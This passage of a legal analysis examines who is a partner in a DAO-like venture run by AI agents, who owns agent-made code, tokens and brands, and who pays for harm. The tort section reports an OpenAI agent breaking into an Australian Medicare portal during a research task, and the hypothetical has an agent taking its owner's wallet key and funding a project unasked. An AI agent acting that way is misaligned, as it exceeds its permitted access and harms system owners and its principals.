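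In November 2024 Chhabria ruled on their motions to dismiss. A company called Dolphin had appeared in the case and argued that Lido was merely autonomous software. Chhabria answered that voting, keeping a treasury and hiring staff were the actions of "an entity run by people". He found that Samuels had adequately alleged a partnership by claiming that the founders had agreed to run the service to make money. Lido did not need to have already paid profits to its token holders.

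The investors pointed out that a partnership normally admits a new partner only with everyone's consent, but anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria treated the consent requirement as a default that partners can change, even by implied agreement, and inferred from the DAO's design that the founders had changed it. The founders had set up some companies to run a website, but these could not be Lido's legal form because they disclaimed control of Lido in their own documents.

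Samuels did not argue that every token holder was a partner. His theory covered only holders able to "meaningfully participate" in the business, which would leave out a small buyer like Samuels himself. Chhabria went through the four investors on that basis:

- Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total. It had reportedly guided Lido's development and contributed research and code.
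- Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million, announced that it would be a "governance participant" and expressed at least one view on Lido's direction.
- Dragonfly was "a closer call". It had spent $25 million, then used its tokens to vote for a further sale to itself, and said that it looked forward to a more active role.
- Robot Ventures had joined other buyers in a purchase of 30 million tokens. Lido had called it a strategic partner and one of its founders had praised Lido, but the complaint did not allege that it had done or said anything about governance.

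Chhabria kept the first three in the case and dismissed Robot Ventures, but allowed Samuels to ask to bring it back if evidence emerged that it had participated. An investor that had to pay could seek contributions from other partners, including any Samuels had not named. Partners that joined late might not be liable for earlier acts.

No later published ruling appears to have settled who Lido's partners were. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, said at the time that the investors faced significant risk but that Samuels's case "may still fall apart".

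### Frozen funds at Arbitrum DAO

A 2026 dispute raised the issue in New York. In April, a hacker stole $292 million in cryptocurrency from a service called Kelp DAO. The Security Council of another organization, Arbitrum DAO, froze about $71 million of it. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that families with more than $877 million in unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea claimed the frozen money as North Korean property. On May 1 their lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, served a court-authorized restraining notice on Arbitrum DAO by posting it on the DAO's governance forum. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* adds that he served three writs of execution, which are orders to seize property to satisfy a judgment.

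The members voted anyway, and 90.96 percent favored releasing the money to a fund for the hack's victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Voting for a transfer that a court has forbidden is personally risky. Index.vn's *Manhattan Court Allows Transfer of $71 Million in ETH From Arbitrum DAO* reports that Judge Margaret Garnett modified the notice to permit the transfer to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, and specified that those taking part would not be violating the freeze.

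ForkLog, another cryptocurrency outlet, writes that the court papers classify Arbitrum DAO as a general partnership. Such a classification is much weaker than a finding by a judge who has considered the elements of a partnership. The dispute was about who owned the frozen money, and it could be settled without deciding whether Arbitrum's voters owe its debts.

### What the rulings leave undecided

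None of the three California cases reached a trial on whether a token holder was a partner. In bZx and Lido the judges assumed the complaints' allegations were true, and in Ooki nobody contested the facts. Orrick declined to adopt the findings of fact the CFTC had drafted, because a default judgment did not require them. Chhabria cited an earlier decision about another DAO, *Houghton v. Leshner* (2023), for the view that the precise limits of liability were "more appropriately tested on a full evidentiary record". The rulings come from federal trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other courts. The state's appellate courts have the final say on California partnership law.

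The courts have also defined membership differently. The CFTC emphasized voting as the way people join a DAO. Orrick's reasoning included token holders who never voted. The bZx ruling likewise counted every holder, and attached personal liability to holding tokens. In Lido, Samuels's narrower theory was enough to keep three investors in the case, but Chhabria said evidence might instead show a partnership of the founders alone, or of everyone who held any tokens. A person with a few dollars' worth of tokens would be a partner under the bZx ruling but probably not under Samuels's theory.

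In the Lido ruling, Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures, even though it had bought tokens and one of its founders had spoken well of Lido in public. He did count Andreessen Horowitz's opinion on governance against it, together with its $70 million purchase and its public promise to take part. DL News quoted critics' complaint that "any DAO participation (even posting in a forum) could be sufficient" to make a member liable, which overstates the ruling. A forum post by someone with no tokens and no share of the profits would be very weak evidence of co-ownership.

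The critics have a better point about uncertainty. Chhabria set no minimum for "meaningful" participation, so a large holder who writes often and persuasively on the forum can't know whether a court would call that management. Even a weak claim may be expensive to defend against if it survives a motion to dismiss. The post on Eric Goldman's blog also raises the concern that people who buy tokens later could take on unlimited liability for old debts, although the rule protecting new partners from earlier obligations should reduce that risk.

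### Partners who never knew of the venture

AI agents are not persons, so the only possible partners in the booking project are Ana's firm, Ben and whoever is behind the wallet. The agents' work is evidence of what those principals did, provided a court attributes it to them.

The DAO cases are an imperfect guide here. Chhabria and Orrick both rejected the claim that a DAO was just software, and both relied on people who made decisions for it. Ana's firm could say that no human voted on anything in the booking project, where the three AI agents chose, wrote, priced and sold the product. This objection fails if a court accepts that the agents' messages and actions are legally those of the people who deployed them, as the tool theory suggests. Otherwise, the customers have much less evidence that anyone was running a business together.

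As with the contract, much depends on Ben's instructions. If he told his AI agent to find and fund paying projects, he meant to make money in ventures with others and left the choice of which ones to his software. He might compare himself to Robot Ventures, which only invested, but the agent also wrote code and helped run the business. On the tool theory, that makes him look more like Paradigm, whose technical work counted toward its being a partner. I expect a court would treat Ben as a partner in that case, even if he never learned what the product was.

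If Ben wanted help only with his email, a contract between the AI agents, even a binding one, would not by itself show that he was carrying on a business with anyone. The customers would point to section 202, under which he need not have intended a partnership. They might add UETA's rule on unreviewed contracts, and that a partnership agreement can be oral or implied. But section 202 applies to people who don't realize that the law treats their business as a partnership, and Ben didn't know there was a business. Chhabria asked whether each investor had "agreed to jointly participate in its management". Orrick found consent in Ooki partly because holders could get rid of their tokens, which is impossible for someone who doesn't know he has a stake.

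Later conduct that could bind Ben to the contract, such as knowingly keeping his stake, would also make him look like a co-owner. The date he found out could therefore matter a great deal. If Ana's firm and the wallet holder were already partners, and Ben joined them only after the customers lost money, he could lose his stake but should not have to pay the older debt from his own money.

RUPA has a separate rule for people who are not partners but let others believe they are. If the tool's website named Ben as a co-owner and he knowingly left his name there, a customer who relied on that when buying the tool might be able to hold him liable as if he were a partner. A false claim that his AI agent posted without his knowledge would be a weaker basis for liability, because the rule depends on his own words or conduct, or on his consent.

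### Who owes the remaining $1.7 million

If the customers prove fault under the tort rules and collect the whole $300,000 treasury, they can demand the remaining $1.7 million from any one of the three principals, provided all three are partners. Unless they agree otherwise, partners share profits equally and losses in the same proportions as profits, so each should end up paying about $566,667. If one cannot or will not pay, RUPA requires the others to cover the missing share when they wind up the business.

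| Who the partners are | Who owes the customers $1.7 million | Final shares by default |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's firm, Ben and an identified wallet holder | Any of the three, for the full sum | About $566,667 each |
| The same three, but nobody can find the wallet holder | In practice, Ana's firm or Ben, for the full sum | $850,000 each |
| Ana's firm and Ben, with no person behind the wallet | Either of them, for the full sum | $850,000 each |
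| Ana's firm and the wallet holder, because Ben did not know | Either of them, for the full sum | $850,000 each, or all of it on Ana's firm if the holder stays hidden |
| Nobody | Only someone liable on another ground, such as personal fault | Partnership law sets none |

A partner owes more than its share if the other partner can't pay. If Ben can pay only $50,000, Ana's firm owes the remaining $1.65 million, although it put in the same $20,000 as he did. If there is no partnership, the customers must prove whose AI agent wrote the flaw, and may have to bear the loss themselves.

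Ana should be safe from personal liability if her firm is a company with limited liability and the firm was the partner. She should check who owned the wallet that paid the $20,000, because if it was her private wallet, the customers could argue that she was the partner herself. In bZx, the founders' companies did not shield them because the users had sued the founders personally, as token holders.

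The terms of sale might also protect the partners, since a claimant can agree not to pursue them. The bZx defendants relied on their trading website's terms of use, but the Southern District of California held that the users were not bound by them. The users had never had to click "I agree", and the link to the terms was in small type at the bottom of the homepage, below at least eighteen others. Ana's lawyer will want to know what the AI agents showed each buyer.

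The customers should name Ana's firm and Ben individually as well as the project, because a judgment against the project alone could be collected only from the treasury. They could ask the court to let them serve the project through its support chat, as the CFTC did with Ooki DAO. But if an AI agent answers that chat and no human reads it, a judge may doubt that the message would give anyone actual notice. If the wallet holder lives abroad, the customers would have to find that person and also show, as with Bean, that the holder had enough contact with the place where they sued.

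## Deciding who owns what the AI agents made

The customers can take the $300,000 treasury only if it belongs to someone who owes them money. The principals also care who owns the booking tool, because it may be worth more than the treasury once somebody fixes the flaw, and Ana's firm would like to stop competitors from copying it.

The project's main assets are the code, the brand, a customer list and the money, and different rules apply to each. Copyright depends on having an author and a patent on having an inventor, so it matters a great deal that no human did the work. The difficulty with the money is that the person who can spend it may not own it.

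### Copyright in code that no human wrote

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, spent years trying to register a copyright in a picture made by his "Creativity Machine". According to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he listed the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal, holding that the Copyright Act requires a work "to be authored in the first instance by a human being".

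The judges reasoned mainly from other parts of the statute, which make no sense if the author is a machine. A copyright belongs to the author from the start, but a machine cannot own property. The term usually depends on how long the author lives, and a surviving spouse and children can inherit some of the author's rights. Thaler also relied on the "works made for hire" rule, which treats an employer as the author of what its employees write. The judges answered that this rule gives an employer the rights in work that a human has created. Ana's firm can therefore own the code its staff write, but it cannot claim its AI agent's code by comparing the agent to an employee.

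The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. Morgan Lewis notes in *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) that the justices could still take up the question in a later case. Thaler had also made the case unusually simple by stating that the machine worked autonomously. He argued too late that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, so the appeals court did not have to decide how much a human user must contribute.

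The U.S. Copyright Office set out a test for copyright in AI output in January 2025, in the second part of its report on AI. According to *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), a human author must have "determined sufficient expressive elements". A person can meet this test if their own work is visible in the output, or if they arrange or modify the output creatively. With current technology, prompts alone are not enough because they "do not provide sufficient human control", the Office wrote in a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship* (2025).

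The Office illustrated the point with an AI-generated picture of a cat. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details the prompt left open, including the cat's breed, its pose and the clothes under its robe. The system also added a human hand the user had not requested. The Office did not think repeated prompting changes the legal result, since it gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them.

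Photographers don't control every detail of a picture either, yet they have had copyright since the nineteenth century. The usual explanation is that a photographer chooses the angle, the light and the moment. A programmer who gives an AI agent a twenty-page specification might similarly claim to have chosen the structure of the code. Courts do not have to follow the Office's report, so that argument is still worth making.

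It doesn't help Ben, because he wrote one sentence asking for projects that pay, and nothing in that sentence appears in the code. In the United States, the parts the AI agents wrote very probably have no copyright, so anyone who lawfully obtains a copy can reuse them.

But if one of Ana's employees rewrites the payment screens, the firm owns the copyright in her changes, though not in the code around them. To register the copyright, the firm has to tell the Copyright Office which substantial parts came from AI and exclude them from the claim. A few evenings of editing could give Ana's firm the only copyright in the project, even though the AI agents did nearly all the work. The tool may also contain open-source components, which have human authors and come with license conditions.

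### The British rule for computer-generated works

British law protects some works that have no human author, and the protection lasts 50 years. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. With generative AI, that will usually be the person who enters the prompts, according to the law firm RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*.

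An older decision, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), suggests a different answer. The High Court ruled that the author of the images shown on screen during a computer game of pool was the man who had designed the game and written its program, not the player, who had contributed no artistic skill. By analogy, the developer of an AI model might be the author of its output. But the game's designer had drawn the balls and the table, whereas the developer of Ben's model knew nothing about the booking tool. RPC's reading fits the tool better, although a court would still have to decide which of three principals made the arrangements. Courts also require a work to be original, which they now tend to explain as the author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how code without a human author could qualify.

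The rule may not last. The UK government reviewed it in March 2026 and found minimal evidence that anyone actively uses it, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*. The government proposed to keep monitoring and to remove the protection unless evidence of its value appears. *Copyright and AI* (2026), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes removal as likely but deferred. For now, a company that copies the tool in London might face a copyright claim that would fail in San Francisco, but Ana's firm would be taking a risk by building a business on that protection.

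### Inventions without an inventor

The booking tool might contain something patentable, such as a new method of predicting cancellations. Thaler also applied for patents that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court for patent cases held that only a natural person can be an inventor. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023).

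In the British case, Thaler also argued that he owned whatever DABUS invented because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. The court rejected this because the rule about calves concerns physical things, and an invention is not one. Ben therefore can't claim an idea merely because his AI agent produced it. The court left open whether a human could claim to be the inventor by saying the AI was only a sophisticated tool, since Thaler had not made that claim.

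American patent examiners now work on that basis. In its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) withdrew its February 2024 guidance and returned to the ordinary test of conception, which requires an inventor to have had a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. The idea must be a specific solution, not just "a general goal or research plan." The USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. When several humans work on an invention with AI, examiners apply the usual rules for joint inventors only to the humans. The USPTO will not accept a priority claim based on a foreign application that names an AI tool as the sole inventor.

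The guidance does not settle whether a person can be the inventor of something she learned from an AI system's output. Suppose Ana's engineer reads the cancellation method in the code and can describe it precisely. She now has a complete idea of the invention in her mind, but she did not think of it. If she had learned it from another person, that person would be the inventor, but here there is no other person. Under the 2024 guidance, somebody who merely recognized an AI system's output as an invention was not necessarily an inventor, but the USPTO has withdrawn all of that guidance.

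The engineer could probably get an application past an examiner, because the USPTO generally presumes that the named inventors are the right ones. But if Ana's firm later sues a competitor for infringement, the competitor can demand the chat records. If those records show that the AI agents worked out the method before any human had heard of it, the firm could lose the patent.

### Protection that does not need an author

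Ana's firm and Ben can still protect the tool in other ways, such as through trade secret law, which covers information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the usual American definitions, it doesn't matter who created the information. If the tool runs on a private server and customers see only the booking page, the code can remain a trade secret as long as nobody leaks it. If the AI agents sold copies that buyers install themselves, the buyers may be free to study how the tool works. The code is no longer secret if the agents posted it in a channel that outsiders could read.

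Contracts can fill some of that gap. The terms of sale could forbid buyers to copy the tool or take it apart. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it wouldn't stop a stranger who finds the code online from copying it. And as the bZx defendants showed, a website's terms can easily fail to bind even its own users.

Possession also matters, because whoever controls the code repository, the hosting account and the domain name can keep the business running and shut the others out. If all three are in Ben's name, Ana's firm has to go to court to get anything, and it may struggle to identify a legal right for the court to enforce.

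Ownership of the brand is clearer. Trademark rights in the United States come from using a name to sell something, regardless of whether a human or an AI agent thought of the name. The owner is normally the business that controls the quality of what it sells under the mark. An application to register the mark is void if the applicant doesn't own it, so Ben should not apply in his own name to save time.

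A list of customers' names and email addresses has no copyright in the United States, because copyright does not cover facts, but it may be a trade secret. Britain and the European Union also have a separate database right, which belongs to whoever took the initiative and the risk of investing in the collection. This right could cover a list an AI agent compiled, if the investment was substantial. Privacy law may limit what the list's owner can do with it.

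### What a developer's terms give its users

An AI company's terms of service do not settle who owns the output. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used terms that assign to the user whatever rights the company has in the output, "if any". A company with no copyright in the output has none to assign, so the assignment is mainly a promise that the company itself will not claim the output. OpenAI's terms have also warned that other users may receive similar output, which the assignment does not cover.

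Two of the three AI agents run on the same developer's model. Suppose Ana's agent drafts a file and Ben's agent revises it. Ana's firm has a contract with the developer under which it owns its agent's output, and Ben has the same contract for his agent. Ana's draft was input to Ben's agent, and users normally promise the developer that they have the right to supply their input. Both contracts can be valid at once because each covers only one customer's relationship with the developer, so neither helps a judge decide whether Ana's firm or Ben owns the file.

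The wallet holder's AI agent runs on a different model, whose license might allow only non-commercial use. If so, the holder would breach the license by selling the tool, and the model's developer could sue the holder or cut off access. But Ana's firm and Ben never accepted those terms. To stop them from selling the tool, the developer would normally need a right in the output itself, and it probably has no more copyright in the output than they do. The answer could be different if the three principals were partners and the holder had accepted the license on the partnership's behalf.

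The account an AI agent runs on may belong to someone other than its principal. If Ben ran his AI agent on a client's business account, the client is the "user" under the terms and could claim the output. Terms change often, so each principal should save the version that applied while the AI agents were working.

### When several people own something together

If humans did contribute, they may own the result jointly. Two authors who intend to merge their contributions into a single work become co-owners of the whole. In the United States, each can use the work or grant non-exclusive licenses without the other's permission, but has to share the profits. In Britain, each needs the other's consent to use or license the work. Under American patent law, each co-owner may exploit the invention without paying the others. A written agreement can change all of these defaults, and few people would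 choose them for a business.

Partnership law replaces much of this. Under RUPA, property that a partnership acquires belongs to the partnership, not to the individual partners. The act presumes that anything bought with the partnership's money is partnership property, even if it is in one partner's name. If Ben's AI agent registered the domain name using the common treasury, Ben would probably hold it for the partnership. If the agent used Ben's own card before the treasury existed, and nothing indicated that it was buying for a partnership, the domain name is presumed to be his.

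A partnership cannot create a copyright in work that has no human author, and it does not automatically receive copyrights that do exist. An American copyright can be transferred only through a signed document, so Ana's firm keeps the copyright in the employee's payment screens until it signs a transfer. An electronic signature can be enough, but it is unclear whether an AI agent's message in a chat channel would count as the firm's signature.

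### Holding the key and owning the money

A blockchain records which tokens are at which address, and anyone with the address's private key can move them. Having the key does not by itself give someone title, the legal right to the tokens, so the Kelp DAO hacker controlled the stolen tokens without owning them.

An AI agent with a wallet is in a similar position, even if it has stolen nothing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it a misconception that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous. The agent can make payments without waiting for approval, but its operator can still switch off the servers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a set of checks called "Know Your Agent", which separate an agent's wallet and spending limits from the legal person behind it. Ana's lawyer needs a list of who holds keys to the treasury, to see who could empty it tonight, and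 a list of who contributed money, which is where any argument about title begins.

Tokens were somewhat hard to classify as property under English law. The law traditionally recognized two kinds of personal property: things in possession, such as a car, and things in action, such as a debt, which a person can enforce only by suing. Crypto-tokens do not fit easily into either, as the Law Commission explains in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*. Since December 2, 2025, the act has made clear that a thing can be property even if it fits neither category. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 comes into force*, regards the act as confirming what the courts had already decided. Shakespeare Martineau's *Property (Digital Assets) Act 2025 explained* lists areas where property status matters, including theft, trusts, insolvency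 and inheritance.

The act does not determine who owns a token. A judge would still have to decide that from who paid for it and on what understanding. Control can still matter, because many American states have adopted commercial rules under which someone who buys tokens in good faith and gains control of them can keep them despite an earlier owner's claim. If any of the three AI agents can move the treasury alone, the principals may prove that they owned the tokens but be unable to recover them from an innocent buyer.

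An owner does not lose title just by being hard to find. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, describes a hypothetical AI agent that goes on trading after its owner's death because the blockchain does not distinguish a dead owner from an inactive one. It proposes a registry of deaths, a human heir named in advance and a community vote if there is no heir. Under existing law, the tokens already pass to the dead person's estate, but the executor lacks the key, which the AI agent holds. If there are no heirs, the state usually takes the property. American unclaimed-property laws rely on companies such as exchanges to report dormant accounts, but a privately held wallet may have no such company to report it.

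The hardest case is a wallet that an AI agent filled through its own sales after its deployer lost interest. If the software is the deployer's tool, the earnings probably belong to the deployer. If the deployer deliberately gave up both the agent and its earnings, the tokens may be abandoned, and the first person to take control of them might then own them. Ana's firm and Ben should not assume that the missing wallet holder did this. If they have to give up the disputed share, they can ask a court to hold it while anyone with a claim comes forward.

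### Truth Terminal and its foundation

Truth Terminal is an AI agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey built on an open-source model and allowed to post on X. Traders created a cryptocurrency called GOAT in response to its posts. People gave Truth Terminal tokens that were at one point worth more than a million dollars, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, and commentators called it the first AI millionaire.

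Ayrey controlled the wallet. *Truth Terminal*, an entry in the cryptocurrency encyclopedia IQ.wiki, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he managed it and would transfer it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)". The entry also reports that existing law treated the growing holdings as his personal property, which affected his taxes. If so, his personal creditors could have pursued the tokens, and his heirs would have inherited them if he had died.

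In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to hold Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that the foundation was meant to protect the AI agent from interference and could hire staff, award grants and buy computing equipment. That month Ayrey and a finance committee accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for part of the wallet's holdings in another token and put some of the proceeds into GOAT. Humans made the largest reported financial decision about the money, though they described it as Truth Terminal's.

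Ayrey called the foundation a short-term solution and compared it to "guardianship" or "custody" in a post that Coinlive reproduced, apparently in a rough translation. He eventually wanted Truth Terminal to be a sovereign, independent entity. The guardianship comparison is legally inexact, because a child with a guardian can own property and Truth Terminal cannot. If the foundation is a legal entity, it owns the assets, and the AI agent is at most the purpose for which the foundation holds them. Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025) recommends the same structure for AI projects, using a Cayman Islands foundation company.

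Neither Coinlive nor ChainCatcher names the country whose law governs the foundation. Truth Terminal cannot sue if the people in charge spend the money on themselves, and that country's law determines who can. The foundation may also hold less intellectual property than it appears to. Ayrey told the Collective Intelligence Project that he selects among branches of the AI agent's output, which might support a claim to a creative selection, but posts that no person wrote or shaped would have no American copyright.

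Holding money in a foundation does not keep it for an AI project if someone else has a better claim to it. Eliza Labs, which makes open-source software for AI agents, also had a token and a foundation. In August 2026 its founder, Shaw Walters, said the team had used its remaining treasury to settle a class action and that the foundation was winding down, as The Block reported in *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026).

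### The booking tool's assets

The table assumes that Ana's firm, Ben and an identifiable wallet holder are partners under American law, and that no human edited the code.

| Asset | Likely owner | Legal reason | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Nobody owns a copyright; the partnership may own a trade secret | No human wrote it, but secret information can still be property | Buyers may be able to read the code, and open-source parts have their own authors |
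| Brand | The partnership | It used the name to sell the tool | The domain name may be in one principal's name |
| Customer list | The partnership, as a trade secret | The list is valuable and not public | Each AI agent may have kept a copy, and privacy law limits its use |
| $300,000 | The partnership, whose creditors come first | The partners contributed $60,000 and the rest came from sales | Anyone with the key may be able to move it, and Ben may not have authorized his $20,000 |

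If there were no claims against the project, each of the three partners would get back $20,000 plus a third of the $240,000 gain, for a total of $100,000. If no person is behind the third wallet, Ana's firm and Ben might split the gain and receive $140,000 each, including the $20,000 each put in, leaving that wallet's $20,000 for whoever can prove a right to it.

Without a partnership, it is harder to predict how much each side would get. Ben could argue that he put in $20,000, a third of the original fund, and so should get a third of what it became. Ana's firm might reply that the gain came from the tool rather than the deposits, and that its AI agent did most of the work. Because there is no copyright in the code, neither side can settle the argument by pointing to a registered owner.

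Claiming $100,000 is risky for Ben, because taking a share of the profits would help the customers show that he was a partner. Partners are paid only after the partnership's creditors, so if the customers win, his share is worth nothing and he could owe the shortfall himself. If his AI agent found the wallet key by itself, he would do better to ask only for his $20,000 back, as money taken without his permission, and give up the other $80,000.

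## Deciding who pays when the project causes harm

The customers have a claim on the treasury, and on the principals' own money, only if someone is legally responsible for the flaw. This is true even if the project is a partnership, because a partnership does not make an accident a legal wrong.

The customers bought the tool, so they would look first at the contract of sale. A seller breaks that contract if the product does not do what the seller promised, even if nobody was careless. But terms of sale often cap such claims, and the customers can use the contract only against the seller. A traveler whose room the tool has given away has no contract with the project, and the customers have none with the developer of the model. Those claims depend on tort law, which covers wrongs between people who may never have dealt with each other. A claimant would normally start with the deployer's own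 carelessness, then ask whether the deployer is liable for the AI agent's actions as an employer is for an employee's. The claimant would next ask whether the developer is liable for a defective product and whether several defendants took part in one wrong.

### The Medicare breach: one firm as developer and deployer

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website, and reached public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

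As with the Hugging Face break-in, the defendant is obvious. OpenAI can't blame a careless customer, and a court doesn't have to decide whether the training or the supervision was at fault, because OpenAI did both.

The date of the breach could matter, because a firm that knows its agents have broken in once can hardly call the next break-in a surprise. The Hugging Face break-in was in July, so a breach in June would have come before it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) puts the breach on July 18, not in June.

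Damages would be harder to prove. AsiaOne describes the portal's contents as aggregate data about health spending. If the non-public files were also aggregate data, no patient lost privacy, and the main loss was the time officials spent investigating and securing the site. Courts are often reluctant to compensate financial loss without injury or property damage.

Another lawsuit may show how much care a developer has to take. California sued the OpenAI Foundation on November 16, 2026, over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

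### The deployer's own negligence

To win a negligence claim against Ben, the customers have to prove that he owed them a duty of care, that he was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and that this caused a loss of a kind he should have foreseen. California law starts from a broad duty of care. According to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the Civil Code, everyone is responsible for injuries that result from their lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person.

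An AI agent owes nobody a legal duty, so a court would examine Ben's choices, such as whether he capped the agent's spending, required a test before it released any code, or ever checked its work. The court would have little guidance in judging those choices. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents define who is responsible for damage by rogue agents or how careful companies have to be.

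An AI agent's autonomy mainly complicates the question of foreseeability. Mukherjee and Chang argue that autonomy can protect every human involved from liability, because the user gave a general and lawful instruction and the software chose the harmful method. Blycha and colleagues reply that a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. They cite, among other cases, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the explosion burned him. He won because burns are an obvious danger of paraffin lamps, even though nobody would have expected an explosion. On this view, the unpredictability of AI agents is itself a foreseeable risk, and each published incident makes that harder to deny.

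English lawyers have largely accepted the second view. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The panel considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*).

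Faulty code is among the most foreseeable harms from software. If Ben told his AI agent to find and fund paying projects, he should have realized that it might sell something that didn't work. If he asked only for help with email, the obvious risks were lost messages and embarrassing replies. In that case, the customers would have to argue that a careful person would have kept his wallet key away from the software.

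The customers would also have to prove causation. Suppose Ben should have reviewed the code before its release. If a competent reviewer would have missed the flaw, his failure to review it made no difference. An engineer could ordinarily test this by running the system again with the review in place, but an AI agent may write different code on each run. The customers would need the original logs, and probably an expert to say how often this kind of review catches this kind of flaw.

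California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), in effect since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". A defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence that any other person or entity was at fault. Ben therefore can't tell a California jury that his AI agent acted on its own, but he can argue that no careful person would have expected what happened. Both arguments may rely on the same chat logs, so trial judges will have to separate the permitted argument from the barred one. The ban probably also stops him from asking the jury to assign a percentage of the blame to the software. It doesn't give the customers a new claim, and they still have to prove every element of negligence.

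The customers' largest problem may be the economic loss rule, which isn't specific to AI. In most American states, a buyer who suffers purely financial loss from a defective product generally has to sue in contract. English negligence law also restricts claims for such losses unless the defendant took on responsibility toward the claimant. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because an AI system underestimated Christmas demand. If the flaw in the booking tool only caused lost sales, the rule could defeat both the negligence claim against Ben and any product claim against the developer. The customers are in a stronger position if the flaw damaged their equipment, and possibly if it destroyed their records, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property. Exceptions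 differ from state to state, so a lawyer would want to establish exactly what losses make up the $2 million before drafting anything.

### Vicarious liability: whether an AI agent is like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a human employee of Ben's had carelessly introduced the same flaw, the customers would have to prove that the employee was negligent and that the negligence was connected with the job, but not that Ben himself did anything wrong.

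Several scholars would extend vicarious liability to software. Kolt cites articles by Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis that compare AI systems to employees. But vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another has committed, and only a legal person can commit a wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the UK taskforce rejected vicarious liability for AI for this reason. The American *Restatement* of agency law supports the same conclusion because it treats programs as instruments. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a person who uses AI negligently.

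So the tool theory binds Ben to contracts he never read, but in tort, a person whose tool injures someone normally pays only if he was careless with it. A business that replaces a careless employee with an equally error-prone AI agent may therefore reduce its liability, which seems hard to justify to the person who suffers the loss.

English law partly closes that gap through "non-delegable" duties, which a person remains responsible for even when someone else does the work. The taskforce's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. An ordinary software seller owes its customers no such duty. Someone who does owe one is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm, even if using the AI was reasonable. A hospital that relied on the booking tool could owe compensation to a patient who missed urgent treatment, and could then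 bring claims against Ana's firm and Ben.

Agency law can also apply between a company that supplies an AI system and the companies that use it. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI hiring software had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the vendor, a legal person, rather than its software.

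Mukherjee and Chang describe a middle course from Roman law. A slave had no legal personality but could trade with a fund that the master had set aside. The master owed the whole debt if he had ordered the transaction, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund. Under a similar rule today, Ben would be fully liable for a project he had asked for. If he had not asked for it, he would be liable only up to the amount of money his AI agent controlled. But the Roman rule covered commercial debts, not injuries caused by carelessness, and no modern court has adopted it for AI agents.

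### Product liability and the developer

The developer may be the only party that can pay $2 million. To win a product liability claim against it, a claimant has to prove that the model is a product, that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

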